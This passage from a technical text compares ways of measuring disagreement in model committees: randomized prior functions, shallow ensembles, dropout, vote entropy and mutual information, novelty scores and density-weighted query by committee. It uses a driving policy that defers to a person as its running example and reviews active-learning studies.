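Neither method ensures disagreement where there are no data. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) makes this point about an agent that learns from rewards and has to explore. If the agent has only received rewards of zero, every bootstrap sample contains only zeros, so the samples contain no evidence that an untried action might earn a reward. Likewise, if nobody braked in the demonstrations used to train a driving policy, no bootstrap sample will include braking.

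Their solution is to give each member k a second network, p_k, with random weights that training never changes. The member's output is

f_k(x) + β × p_k(x),

where f_k is the trainable network and β sets the strength of the random part. Training adjusts f_k until the sum fits the labels. Take β = 1 and a familiar road on which the correct steering value is 0.2. If the fixed networks of two members output 0.8 and −0.5 there, their trainable networks learn −0.6 and 0.7, and both sums equal 0.2. In front of a dark signal, the fixed networks might output −1.1 and 0.6 while the trainable ones, which have had no practice at cancelling them there, output −0.3 and 0.4. The members then propose −1.4 and 1.0, and the car has a reason to ask.

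For linear models with Gaussian noise, a version of this method that also adds random noise to the labels gives exact draws from the posterior, which ordinary training does not. There is no such proof for deep networks. Someone has to choose β, and the trainable part may keep cancelling the random part well outside the training data. The members will also agree if both networks respond almost identically to a dark signal and a lit one, because the random parts will then add almost the same output to each signal's prediction.

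### Cheaper committees

A ten-member committee of either kind takes ten times as much computation to train and run as one model. If one pass through the policy takes 20 milliseconds, ten passes in sequence take 200 milliseconds. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels 3 metres in that time. Running the members in parallel removes the added delay but needs about ten times the hardware.

One way to reduce computation is to share most of the network. Lee and colleagues let members share their early layers and branch later. In the extreme case, a single trunk feeds several heads, each with its own weights for the last layer or last few layers. If one head accounts for 5% of a single model's computation, a trunk with ten heads takes 0.95 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as much. But the heads can only disagree about what the trunk passes on. If the trunk discards the difference between a dark signal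 and a lit one, no head can recover it. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, describe the benefits of such shallow ensembles as weaker and less consistent than those of deep ensembles, and cite benchmarks in which single models sometimes did better at deciding when to abstain.

Dropout makes a committee out of one trained network. During training, it switches off a random subset of the network's units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016) to leave dropout on after training, run the same input through the network several times and treat each pass as a committee member. A committee of ten then needs only one training run, but still needs ten passes per input. Osband and colleagues object that with a fixed dropout rate, the spread among passes need not shrink as data accumulate. The car might then keep deferring to a person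 about school buses after training on thousands of examples.

With large pre-trained models, engineers can freeze the shared weights and train a small adapter for each member. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 8 has 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the original 16.8 million. Ten adapters add 4% to storage, but each member still needs its own pass through the large model. The members also start from the same pre-trained weights, and Zhou and colleagues note that models fine-tuned this way tend to be too similar for a committee of them to help much.

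| Committee | Training cost (one model = 1) | Cost per decision (one model = 1) | Source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten bagged models | 10 | 10 | Resampled data, plus any randomness in training |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 10 | 10 | Starting weights and order of examples |
| One trunk, ten heads at 5% each | About 1.45 | About 1.45 | Starting weights of the heads |
| Dropout, ten passes | About 1 | About 10 | Units switched off at random |
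| Ten adapters on one model | Ten fine-tuning runs | About 10 | Starting weights and training order of the adapters |
| Large model with a small one | 1.1 to 1.2 | 1.1 to 1.2 | Different architectures and separate pre-training |

The last row is the method Zhou and colleagues propose. They pair a large model with a much smaller "sidekick", fine-tune each separately and take a weighted sum of their raw class scores, tuning the two weights on held-out data. For example, an image classifier that uses 15 billion operations per input and is 84.1% accurate can be paired with one that uses 1.6 billion and is 79.7% accurate. The smaller model adds about 11% to the computation, whereas even a two-member deep ensemble adds 100%.

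Zhou and colleagues tested such pairs on five image-classification test sets, with four different large models. The pairs' uncertainty scores separated wrong predictions from right ones better than the large model's own scores in almost every case, even with very small sidekicks. Accuracy improved consistently only once the sidekick added about 10% to the computation. To test whether better predictions explained the better scores, they also kept the large model's predictions and took only the uncertainty from the pair, and most of the improvement remained. The weights matter, since averaging the two models equally could make the pair significantly worse than the large model alone.

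A car could run such a pair more easily than ten full policies. But Zhou and colleagues mainly compared the pair with the large model alone, and they grant that deep ensembles might achieve the same gains with more computation. They also did not test a policy whose actions affect its later inputs.

Their uncertainty score is one minus the highest probability in the combined prediction, so it measures confidence rather than disagreement. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for the large model and 0.3 for the small one, and the two models give braking log-odds of 2 and −1. The combined log-odds are 0.8 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.3, a braking probability of 79%. Log-odds of 1.25 and 1 give the same result, although both models now put the probability of braking above 50%. To tell these cases apart, an engineer can compare the two outputs before adding them, without running either model again. This raw comparison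 will produce more false alarms than one between equally strong models, because when the two disagree, the weaker model is often the one that is wrong.

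## Measuring how much a committee disagrees

A committee of ten policies produces ten outputs for the same camera image, and a deferral rule has to turn them into one number to compare with a threshold. The right formula depends on whether each member outputs a single label, a probability for every label, or a continuous action such as a steering angle.

### Vote entropy

The simplest score needs only the members' votes. Dagan and Engelson (1995), in *Committee-Based Sampling for Training Probabilistic Classifiers*, used a committee to choose which text people should label with parts of speech, and scored its disagreement by vote entropy. If V(c) of k members vote for class c,

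vote entropy = −Σ_c (V(c)/k) log₂(V(c)/k).

The entropy of the committee's votes is 0 when the vote is unanimous. If seven members vote to brake and three vote to carry on, it is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits, and a 5–5 split gives 1 bit. The entropy cannot exceed log₂ of the number of members or the number of classes, whichever is smaller.

Published versions scale the score differently. *Minimizing Manual Annotation Cost In Supervised Training From Corpora* divides it by log k, which gives the 7–3 vote a score of 0.27 and caps the score at 0.30 when ten members choose between two classes. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (2011), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers*, divide by the highest value the unscaled score can reach, so the result always runs from 0 to 1. Rescaling doesn't change how one committee ranks its inputs, but a threshold tuned for one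 version is wrong for the other.

### Divergence from the average prediction

Votes discard the probabilities behind them. A member that gives braking a 51% chance casts the same vote as one that gives it 99%. To keep that information, one can compare each member's probabilities with the committee's average using the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) log₂(P(y)/Q(y)),

which is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they move apart. Let p_m be the prediction of member m, and p̄ the average over all M members. The disagreement score is the mean of D(p_m‖p̄). Argamon-Engelson and Dagan credit this score to McCallum and Nigam (1998), in *Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification*, who combined it with density-weighted selection, a preference for documents that resemble many others.

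Expanding the logarithm gives

mean divergence = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) log₂ p_m(y) − Σ_y [(1/M) Σ_m p_m(y)] log₂ p̄(y).

The double sum is minus the average entropy of the members. The square bracket is p̄(y), so the rest of the expression is the entropy of the average prediction. Writing H for entropy,

mean divergence = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m).

In *Active Learning for Probability Estimation using Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Melville, Yang and colleagues (2005) applied this formula, which they called Jensen-Shannon divergence, to committees of 15 bagged decision trees.

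The right-hand side also estimates the mutual information between the label and the model, which is the number of bits that the true label is expected to reveal about which model is correct. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed choosing the inputs for which it is highest, and called the method BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. Their score is

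H[y | x, D] − E_θ[H[y | x, θ]],

where D is the training data and E_θ averages over models θ drawn from the posterior. Replacing the posterior with M committee members gives the mean divergence exactly. Computing the information gain directly would require a new posterior for every candidate input and every label it might receive, whereas this form needs only the current one. In the high-low game every hypothesis gave a definite label, so the members' own entropy was zero and the score reduced to H(s).

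Mutual information has the same range as unscaled vote entropy. The scores behave as follows when the car chooses between braking and carrying on:

| Members' probabilities of braking | Vote entropy (bits) | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven at 1, three at 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Seven at 0.6, three at 0.3 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
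| Four at 0.5 | Depends on how ties break | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two at 1, two at 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Four at 0.99 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

All of these scores would be the same even if the last committee were wrong to brake, because they depend only on the members' outputs.

An example from Argamon-Engelson and Dagan shows that vote entropy and mutual information can rank inputs in opposite orders. A machine flips coins of different colours, each colour with its own unknown chance of heads, and a committee of four estimates those chances. The last column adds the mutual information to their figures:

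| Coin | Members' probabilities of heads | Vote entropy | Average entropy of the members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.55, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| Blue | 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| Green | 0.48, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

The estimates for the blue coin hardly differ, but they fall on both sides of 0.5, so its vote entropy is the highest. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan want this behaviour because their learner only has to find the likelier side of each coin. Every member already votes heads for the red coin, so another label would be wasted. But if the members' estimates are about right, that unanimous vote will be wrong at least 40% of the time. A deferral rule that treated zero vote entropy as safe would never defer to a person on the red coin.

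Houlsby and colleagues objected to votes for a related reason. They built a data set with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes, where more labels help little. Committees of 2 and of 100 members both did poorly on it when they chose inputs by vote, so adding members did not make up for discarding the probabilities. On most of their real data sets, voting did only slightly worse.

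### The average's confidence is a different score

Rearranging the formula for mutual information gives

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + mutual information.

Thresholding the entropy or the highest probability of a committee's averaged prediction tests the committee's confidence rather than disagreement among its members. If four members each give an action a probability of 0.5, the average is the same as when two give it 1 and two give it 0, so no score computed from the average can distinguish the two committees.

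Much of the evidence for ensembles, including the tests by Zhou and colleagues, concerns the average of the members' predictions. Good results may only mean that averaging produces better probabilities. An experiment has to compare disagreement with the confidence of the same committee's average to show that disagreement helps.

The committee's average prediction may also give the better score for deferral. If its probabilities are calibrated, so that actions given an 80% chance of being right are right 80% of the time, then one minus the highest probability is p, the probability of error that the cost rule requires. Disagreement leaves out the part of p that comes from uncertainty the members share. Behind the ambiguous delivery van, every member might put the probability of waiting at 0.5. Mutual information is then zero, while the entropy of the average is one bit. A car that deferred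 on mutual information alone would carry on even when the person at the wheel could resolve the ambiguity. Mutual information is the more useful score here only when the person could not resolve it.

The entropy of the average prediction and the mutual information are nearly equal when every member outputs probabilities close to 0 or 1, because each member's own entropy is then almost zero. With such overconfident members, testing one score effectively tests the other.

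### Small committees understate disagreement

Suppose half the models a training procedure produces give braking a probability of 1, and the other half give it a probability of 0. With unlimited members, the committee's mutual information would be 1 bit. Two members drawn at random agree half the time, so their score averages 0.5 bits. Four members average 0.78 bits and ten average 0.92. Smaller committees score lower because the formula compares members with their own average, which is closer to them than the average of all possible models would be.

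If the score were too low by the same factor on every input, the ranking of inputs would stay the same, though a threshold tuned with ten members would be too high for five. Random variation in the score is a worse problem because it changes the ranking. In this example, a committee of four scores the same input 0 one time in eight, 0.81 half the time and 1 three times in eight.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) note in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that deep ensembles usually have only five to ten members because each takes so much computation to train. They expect such small committees to miss rare predictions systematically, and the estimate of mutual information to be affected most. Committee size matters less for choosing which examples to label, and Argamon-Engelson and Dagan got excellent results in part-of-speech tagging with just two members.

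### When several actions are correct

For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the usual disagreement score is the variance,

(1/M) Σ_m (a_m − ā)²,

where a_m is the action of member m and ā is the average action. It starts at 0, and its maximum is a quarter of the squared width of the allowed range, or 900 for angles between −30 and 30 degrees. It has the same bias as mutual information in small committees, by a factor of exactly (M − 1)/M, and dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes it. A policy that also controls braking needs its actions on a common scale before the variances are added, or the result will depend on the choice of units.

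Variance measures how far apart the proposed actions are, so it is a poor sign of error when several different actions are correct. Suppose a van stands in the middle of a wide road, and half the recorded drivers steered 10 degrees left around it while the other half steered 10 degrees right. If two committee members propose steering left and two propose steering right, the variance is 100, and the car defers to a person although all four proposals are safe. Averaging the proposals would send the car straight ahead into the van.

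Zero variance can be more dangerous. A network trained to minimise squared error on these demonstrations does best by predicting the average of the two angles. All four members then steer straight at the van, so the variance is zero and the car does not defer to a person.

Policies that output a whole distribution over actions can avoid this averaging. Each member might put half its probability on the left and half on the right. If engineers draw one action from each member and compute the variance of the draws, the score will usually be high even though the four distributions are identical. Comparing the distributions avoids this problem. With the angles grouped into left, straight and right, every member predicts (0.5, 0, 0.5) and the mutual information is zero. If two members instead predict (0, 1, 0), it rises to 1 bit. The variance of the members' mean angles would be zero in both cases,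 because every mean is zero.

Mutual information has limitations too. The score is 1 bit when two members are certain of left and two are certain of right, the same as when half the committee heads for the van. Once the members' distributions no longer overlap, the score is also the same whether their angles are 1 degree or 20 degrees apart. Some robot policies generate actions by moving a random starting point along a learned velocity field, so engineers can compare the members' fields instead of their sampled actions. With either comparison, disagreement matters only if it changes the outcome, and none of these formulas includes outcomes.

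### Ignorance or conflict

Researchers commonly interpret the average entropy of the members' predictions as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits this division to Depeweg and colleagues and explains the reasoning. Fixing a hypothesis removes uncertainty about which hypothesis is right, so any entropy left in its prediction must be aleatoric. Because the right hypothesis is unknown, the measure averages that entropy over all hypotheses.

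Wimmer and colleagues accept the algebra but dispute the interpretation. If a learner has no data and treats every probability of braking between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, its epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum. Yet its mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and its average entropy is 0.72 bits. Mutual information reaches 1 bit only if the learner puts half its probability on "always brake here" and half on "never brake here". That belief reflects more knowledge, because it rules out every case in which the right action is partly random. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses better than it measures ignorance.

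They also argue that the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the task, can't be separated from what the learner doesn't know. In experiments that included ten-member deep ensembles, they increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available examples. The randomness stayed the same, but in three of four cases the estimate started high and fell.

Other results are harder to interpret. Shrinking images to 3 × 3 pixels sharply reduced accuracy, but mutual information generally stayed low, although the researchers had expected some rise. The low value is defensible because more 3 × 3 images would not restore the lost detail. A result from a deep ensemble trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones is more worrying for deferral. When the ensemble received random polygons, the supposedly aleatoric part of its uncertainty rose along with the mutual information. A rule based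 on mutual information alone would have ignored the aleatoric part of that increase. The entropy of the average prediction, which includes both parts, behaved fairly sensibly across the tests.

Mutual information still suits the purpose Houlsby and colleagues had in mind, which was choosing which label to request. A learner that knows nothing about a coin gains only 0.28 bits about its bias from one toss, and that gain is the relevant quantity for this choice. It measures the value of one more label and should not be treated as the learner's total ignorance. A deferral rule needs a third quantity, the chance of error on the current input.

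### Disagreement among models and among people

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) tested whether a committee disagrees about the inputs that divide people, using eight pre-trained image classifiers from three architecture families, fine-tuned on two data sets. CIFAR-10H has 10,000 test images of animals and vehicles, with labels from 51 people. FER+ has 3,572 test images of faces, and up to 10 people chose an emotion for each.

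On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images and 33.5% of the FER+ images, all eight models agreed but the annotators did not. On CIFAR-10H, the models were unanimous on 93% of the images the annotators agreed on and 78% of those they disagreed on, so the models' unanimity was a poor guide to whether the annotators agreed.

The 50.4% figure probably overstates the gap, because 51 people have more chances to produce a dissenting vote than eight models do. If each voter independently picked a wrong label 1% of the time, 40% of images would have at least one dissenter among 51 voters, but only 8% would among eight. On FER+, where the numbers of people and models are closer, the models were still unanimous on 46% of the contested images.

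Singh and Pakrashi also measured how similarly the scores ranked the images, using a rank correlation that equals 1 for identical orders and is near 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between the models' vote entropy and the annotators' vote entropy was 0.32 on CIFAR-10H and 0.42 on FER+. The average entropy of the models' predictions had a higher correlation with the annotators' vote entropy, at 0.36 and 0.57. The entropy decomposition would suggest this result, since well-trained models should all give divided probabilities to a truly ambiguous expression, which raises their average entropy but not their disagreement. These models had little chance to learn to do so because each training image had only one label. The comparison also used different architectures, and Singh and Pakrashi leave disagreement within deep ensembles to future work.

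They regard confident agreement on contested images as a critical failure, because people would want an expert to review such cases. The benefit of review depends on how many errors it could prevent. The models were wrong on only 8 of the 5,044 CIFAR-10H images on which they agreed but people did not. Sending all of these images to a person would have required about 630 reviews for each error corrected, even if the person never made a mistake. On FER+, the models were wrong on 103 of 1,195 such images, or 8.6%. That is well above the 3% threshold in the earlier cost example, but that example assumed an expert who errs 1% of the time. Where annotators disagree about a face, a single reviewer will often differ from the majority too, so h is higher, which raises the threshold.

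## Disagreement, confidence and novelty compared in active learning

Most direct comparisons between committee disagreement and alternatives such as confidence and novelty come from active learning, where the test is easy to set up. Researchers use each criterion to choose the same number of inputs to label from the same pool, then compare the resulting models. This is indirect evidence for deferral, because the most useful input to learn from is not always the one the policy is most likely to get wrong.

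### Three ways to score confidence

Write P₁ for the highest probability in a prediction and P₂ for the second highest. The usual confidence scores are

least confidence = 1 − P₁,

margin = P₁ − P₂,

entropy = −Σ_y P(y) log₂ P(y).

A small margin means low confidence, whereas the other two scores grow as confidence falls. With only two actions, all three rank inputs identically. With three or more they can differ, as in these predictions for steering left, straight on or right:

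| Predicted probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.55, 0.225, 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.325 | 1.44 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.57 |

A learner that can request only one label would choose the top row if it used the margin, and the bottom row if it used either of the other scores. Using the margin makes sense for learning because a label for the top row distinguishes between two equally likely actions.

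Least confidence is the natural choice for deferral because it equals p when the probabilities are calibrated. Entropy is higher for the middle row than for the top row, although the most likely action is right 55% of the time in the middle row and 50% of the time in the top row. A deferral rule based on entropy would therefore call a person to the safer case first.

### Measuring novelty without looking at the prediction

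The simplest novelty score is the distance from an input x to the nearest training input, min_j d(x, x_j). Distances between raw pixels mean little, so researchers usually compare a network's internal features instead. Beluch, Genewein and colleagues used the Euclidean distance between outputs of the last fully connected layer in *The power of ensembles for active learning in image classification*. This kind of score depends on what the network has learned to represent. If a dark traffic signal produces nearly the same features as the lit ones in the training set, it will get a low novelty score.

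A learner that requests labels in batches also has to avoid near-duplicates. Suppose each image is a point on a line, with labelled images at 0 and 10 and unlabelled ones at 2, 5, 9, 30 and 31. The two images farthest from any label are 31 and 30, but once a person has labelled one, the other adds little. Core-set selection, a coverage method, handles this by choosing one point at a time:

next point = argmax_i min_{j∈s} d(x_i, x_j),

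where s contains all the points labelled or chosen so far. It picks 31 first. The distance of 30 then falls to 1, so the next choice is 5. The batch covers the line better, but the learner still spends its first label on the most extreme point.

Beluch and colleagues also tested a method that selects representative points instead of distant ones. It scores each unlabelled image by its similarity to the closest selected image, then adds whichever new image raises the total score most. An isolated image raises the total very little, so the method usually does not select it.

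Random network distillation avoids storing and searching the training set. Burda, Edwards and colleagues proposed it in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) to reward game-playing agents for reaching unfamiliar states. For a car, it would work as follows:

1. Create a target network t with random weights and never train it.
2. Train a second network g to reproduce the target's outputs on the training images.
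3. Score each new image by the squared difference between the two outputs, ‖g(x) − t(x)‖².

On an ordinary road the target might output (0.4, −1.0) and the trained network (0.4, −0.9), which gives a score of 0.01. In front of a dark signal they might output (1.2, 0.3) and (0.2, −0.5), which raises the score to 1.64. The fixed random networks in the method of Osband and colleagues work on the same principle, but they alter the committee's proposed actions. Here the score is separate from the steering and braking outputs.

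The method needs no labels, and the driver's behaviour can't affect the score. If half the drivers wait behind a delivery van and half overtake, the score stays the same, because the target always gives the same output for the same image. But the score will also be high for a new billboard that has no bearing on how to drive. It can also be too low if g generalises so well that it matches the target on images unlike any in training.

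### Four scenes on one road

Consider four unlabelled scenes and a committee of four policies. One scene shows a vehicle ahead at a distance where the demonstrations don't settle whether to brake. Another is the ambiguous delivery van. There is also an image from a camera covered in mud, and a school bus with its stop arm out, which every policy treats as an ordinary parked bus. The numbers below are invented, with density on a scale where higher means more similar to the rest of the pool:

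| Scene | Members' probabilities of braking | Least confidence of the average | Mutual information (bits) | Distance to nearest labelled image | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary: vehicle ahead | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Noise: delivery van | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Outlier: muddy camera | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 4.0 | 0.01 |
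| Mislearned: school bus | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Confidence can't distinguish the vehicle ahead from the van, although only a label for the vehicle ahead would teach the policy much. Disagreement ranks the van last, tied with the bus, which suits active learning. But disagreement and distance both rank the mud first. Committee members can produce arbitrary outputs for an image unlike anything in training, and nothing makes those outputs agree.

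Multiplying mutual information by density gives 0.20 for the vehicle ahead and about 0.006 for the mud, so the learner requests the useful label.

No score in the table selects the school bus, because the committee members agree, they are confident, and the image is close to labelled ones. Random selection would choose it as often as any other scene, which is one reason random selection is a harder baseline to beat than it looks.

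### Density-weighted query by committee

McCallum and Nigam combined disagreement with density for classifying text, and *Using Unlabeled Data to Improve Text Classification* (Nigam, 2001) describes the method in detail. Its classifier, naive Bayes, treats a document as a bag of independently drawn words, so a model is little more than a table of word frequencies for each class. The posterior over those frequencies is a Dirichlet distribution, which a computer can sample directly, so the committee is unusually easy to build. Deep networks have no comparable posterior to sample from. The naive Bayes samples are exact only under the model's own assumptions, however, and Nigam acknowledges that people do not write documents by picking words at random.

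The full procedure is:

1. Draw k models from the posterior given the documents labelled so far.
2. Optionally, refine each model with expectation-maximisation, or EM, which alternates between estimating the labels of the unlabelled documents and refitting the model to those estimates.
3. For each unlabelled document, compute the mean divergence of the members' predictions from their average.
4. Multiply this disagreement by the document's density, ask a person to label the document with the highest product, and return to step 1.
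5. When the labels run out, train a final classifier with EM on all the documents.

For density, Nigam compares the word frequencies of a document i with those of every other document h:

density(i) = exp(−β × average over h of D(P_h ‖ λP_i + (1 − λ)P)).

Here P_i and P_h are the word frequencies of the two documents, and P is the word frequencies of the whole collection. Including P keeps the divergence finite when document i lacks a word. Nigam set λ to 0.5 and β to 3, with little tuning. With β = 3, a document whose average divergence is 1 has a density of 0.050, and one whose average divergence is 2 has a density of 0.0025. The second, more unusual document would need about twenty times as much disagreement as the first to be chosen over it.

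This correction became necessary when learners began choosing queries from an entire pool of documents. Earlier committees mostly examined documents one at a time as they arrived, and common kinds of document arrive often, so typical cases were more likely to be queried. Nigam warns that the most disputed document in a pool may come from a sparsely populated region that matters little for accuracy.

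The test data were 4,982 posts from five newsgroups about computing, chosen because their topics are easy to confuse. Each run used a committee of three, began with one labelled post per group and added 200 labels one at a time. Nigam averaged ten runs and mentioned that committee size had made little difference in early trials.

McCallum and Nigam reported that their improved selection needed less than two-thirds as many labels as previous forms of query by committee. Combined with EM, it needed slightly more than half as many labels as either technique alone to reach the same accuracy. These savings can't be attributed to density alone, because the method also draws on the whole pool, whereas earlier committees worked through a stream.

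### Ensembles against dropout and coverage

Beluch and colleagues made a broader comparison with image classifiers. Their committee had five networks, trained on the same data from different starting weights. They compared it with dropout, using 25 passes through one network, with the entropy of a single ordinary network, and with coverage methods. The committee and the dropout network both selected images by the variation ratio,

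variation ratio = 1 − f/M,

where f is the number of votes for the most popular class and M is the number of members or passes. With five networks and ten classes it takes only five values, so a large pool contains many ties.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, each run began with 500 labelled images and added 2,000 per round. The table gives the average number of labels needed over five runs, with the number needed by the same kind of model under random selection in brackets:

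| Test accuracy | Committee of five, variation ratio | Dropout, variation ratio | One network, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4,718 (6,032) | 6,255 (7,470) | 6,711 (7,661) |
| 85% | 7,053 (9,613) | 9,888 (13,248) | 9,959 (13,300) |
| 87.5% | 9,187 (12,830) | 13,388 (not reached) | 12,453 (not reached) |

Beluch and colleagues report that the committee needed 29% fewer labels than the single network to reach 85% accuracy. Most of that difference came from using a committee rather than from how it selected images. A committee trained on randomly selected images reached 85% with 9,613 labels, fewer than the single network needed even with active selection. Compared with random selection for the same kind of model, selecting by disagreement reduced the committee's labels by 27%, and selecting by entropy reduced the single network's by 25%. At 80% accuracy, selection helped the committee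 more clearly than the single network, with reductions of 22% and 12% respectively.

They also tried to separate the effect of selection from that of accuracy by training each kind of model on the images the other had selected. A dropout network trained on the committee's images did almost as well as the committee, and a committee trained on dropout's images did only slightly better than dropout. The choice of images therefore accounted for nearly all the difference in this test. The test used a smaller network than the one used for the table, which may be why the two results conflict. It also compared the committee only with dropout, not with a single network's entropy.

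Some of their other experiments help explain why the committee selected better images than dropout. Giving all five members the same starting weights reduced performance significantly, while giving them the same order of training examples had a negligible effect. Shrinking the members to match the average number of units active under dropout lowered the committee's performance to roughly that of dropout. Three networks beat dropout even when dropout used far more passes, so the members' independence and size mattered much more than their number.

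Better calibration may also have contributed. The Brier score measures the squared error of predicted probabilities, so lower is better. After the initial 500 labels it was 0.09 for the committee, 0.27 for dropout and 0.38 for the single network. After three more rounds it had fallen to 0.02, 0.05 and 0.13. Committees were especially useful when labels were few, and by the end of the experiment dropout's calibration was similar to the committee's.

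These results don't show that disagreement is a better signal than the confidence of the same committee's average prediction. Beluch and colleagues tested selection by epistemic uncertainty alone, with dropout, and found no improvement. In these experiments, the advantage came from using committees to estimate uncertainty, and the choice of formula seems to have mattered less.

Core-set selection, which aims for coverage, was less dependable. It did about as well as random selection on handwritten digits, beat it on CIFAR-10 with a large network and did significantly worse with a small one. Beluch and colleagues suggest that the networks' features differed, or that outliers skewed the greedy procedure, which always chooses the point farthest from those already selected. With 14,500 labels on CIFAR-10, the committee reached 91.5% accuracy, dropout 88.4% and core-set selection 88.2%.

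The savings were smaller on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images. With 240,000 labels, the committee reached 45.8% accuracy using images selected by disagreement and 43.9% using random ones. By straight-line interpolation, random selection would have needed about 265,000 labels to reach 45.8%, so disagreement saved about 9% of the labels. The committee selected 40,000 images at a time because retraining took so much computation, and Beluch and colleagues expect that smaller batches would have helped.

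The result was stronger on medical images, where the task was to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. In this data set, 19% of images showed disease serious enough to refer. After 21,000 labels, about 31% of the training pool, the committee had found 75% of the diseased images, compared with 31% under random selection. Its area under the curve, the chance that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, was 0.983, compared with 0.965. Choosing images by disagreement favoured the rare class even though the learner had no instruction to look for it.

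### Requesting a demonstration

A driving policy may need a demonstration from an expert rather than a label for one frame. In ordinary learning from demonstration, the expert has to guess which examples the robot needs. In *Active Learning from Demonstration for Robust Autonomous Navigation*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2012) proposed two approaches that let a navigation system request specific demonstrations instead. One targets concepts that are novel to the current system, and the other targets concepts about which it is uncertain. They reported better generalisation and less expert interaction with these approaches.

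The distinction between novelty and uncertainty matters more for a vehicle than for a text classifier. Suppose a robot has learned from drives over grass and gravel and now sees a shallow stream. If it used a novelty score, it would request a drive through or around the water, even if every model confidently treated the stream as flat ground. If it used an uncertainty score, it would request a drive over familiar grass and gravel, where the demonstrations don't settle how long a detour over gravel is worth taking to avoid grass. The expert has to complete a whole drive for each request, so a request about terrain the robot will never cross wastes much more time than an unneeded text label.

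A demonstration also contains many decisions. If the expert goes around the stream, the recording includes the approach, the choice of detour, the return to the route and the states along the way. This addresses part of the drift problem that DAgger was designed for, but only near routes the expert takes.

### When chosen labels are no better than random ones

An active learner can get permanently stuck on a suboptimal classifier. The tutorial *active learning* gives an example with four groups of inputs, containing 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data. A learner that always queries close to its current boundary ends with an error of 5%, no matter how many labels it receives, even though a classifier with an error of 2.5% exists.

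These figures could come from a car that brakes whenever the vehicle ahead is closer than some threshold. In 45% of scenes the vehicle is about 60 metres away and the driver carries on. In another 45% it is about 5 metres away and the driver brakes. In 5% it is between 25 and 35 metres away, and the driver brakes if it is closer than 30. In the last 5% the vehicle is a school bus about 45 metres away, and the driver always brakes.

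The first few random labels will probably come from the two large groups, so the learner puts its threshold near 32 metres. It then queries scenes around that distance and refines the threshold to 30. It never queries the scenes at 45 metres and misclassifies all of them. A threshold of 50 metres would classify them correctly and misclassify only the scenes between 30 and 35 metres, which are 2.5% of all scenes.

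A committee of such policies has the same problem. Its members' thresholds all lie close to 30 metres, so the members agree at 45 metres. Core-set selection would do better here, because 45 metres is far from every labelled scene. The failure occurs because the model is too simple for the task and the queries depend entirely on that model.

The tutorial proposes importance weighting for such problems. The learner gives every input some chance q of being queried and counts each label 1/q times. If scenes at 45 metres have a 5% chance, each of their labels counts twenty times. On average, the weighted error of every threshold then matches its true error rate, and with enough labels the learner will move to 50 metres.

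With deep networks, active learning more often disappoints because its gains are small. Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019), in *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, found that results were very sensitive to training choices such as data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. When they also trained on unlabelled images, every method improved greatly but hardly any beat random selection. Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, similarly found that gains from confidence, diversity and committee methods were inconsistent. These gains were marginal or absent with strong regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting accidents of its training set. *Deep Active Learning* (2024) also notes the limits of current methods and the influence of experimental settings.

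This makes the 2018 figures from Beluch and colleagues harder to apply to current practice. They trained their ImageNet networks without data augmentation, for example. Large pre-trained models probably change the comparison again, because they start with useful features and may need few labels for any task, which helps random selection as well as the other selection methods.

Outliers explain some of the failures. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested active learning on questions about images, with five models and four data sets. A wide range of selection criteria failed to beat random selection. The criteria kept selecting questions that the models could not learn to answer, such as those that require reading text in the image or outside knowledge. Removing these questions from the pool made active learning more efficient.

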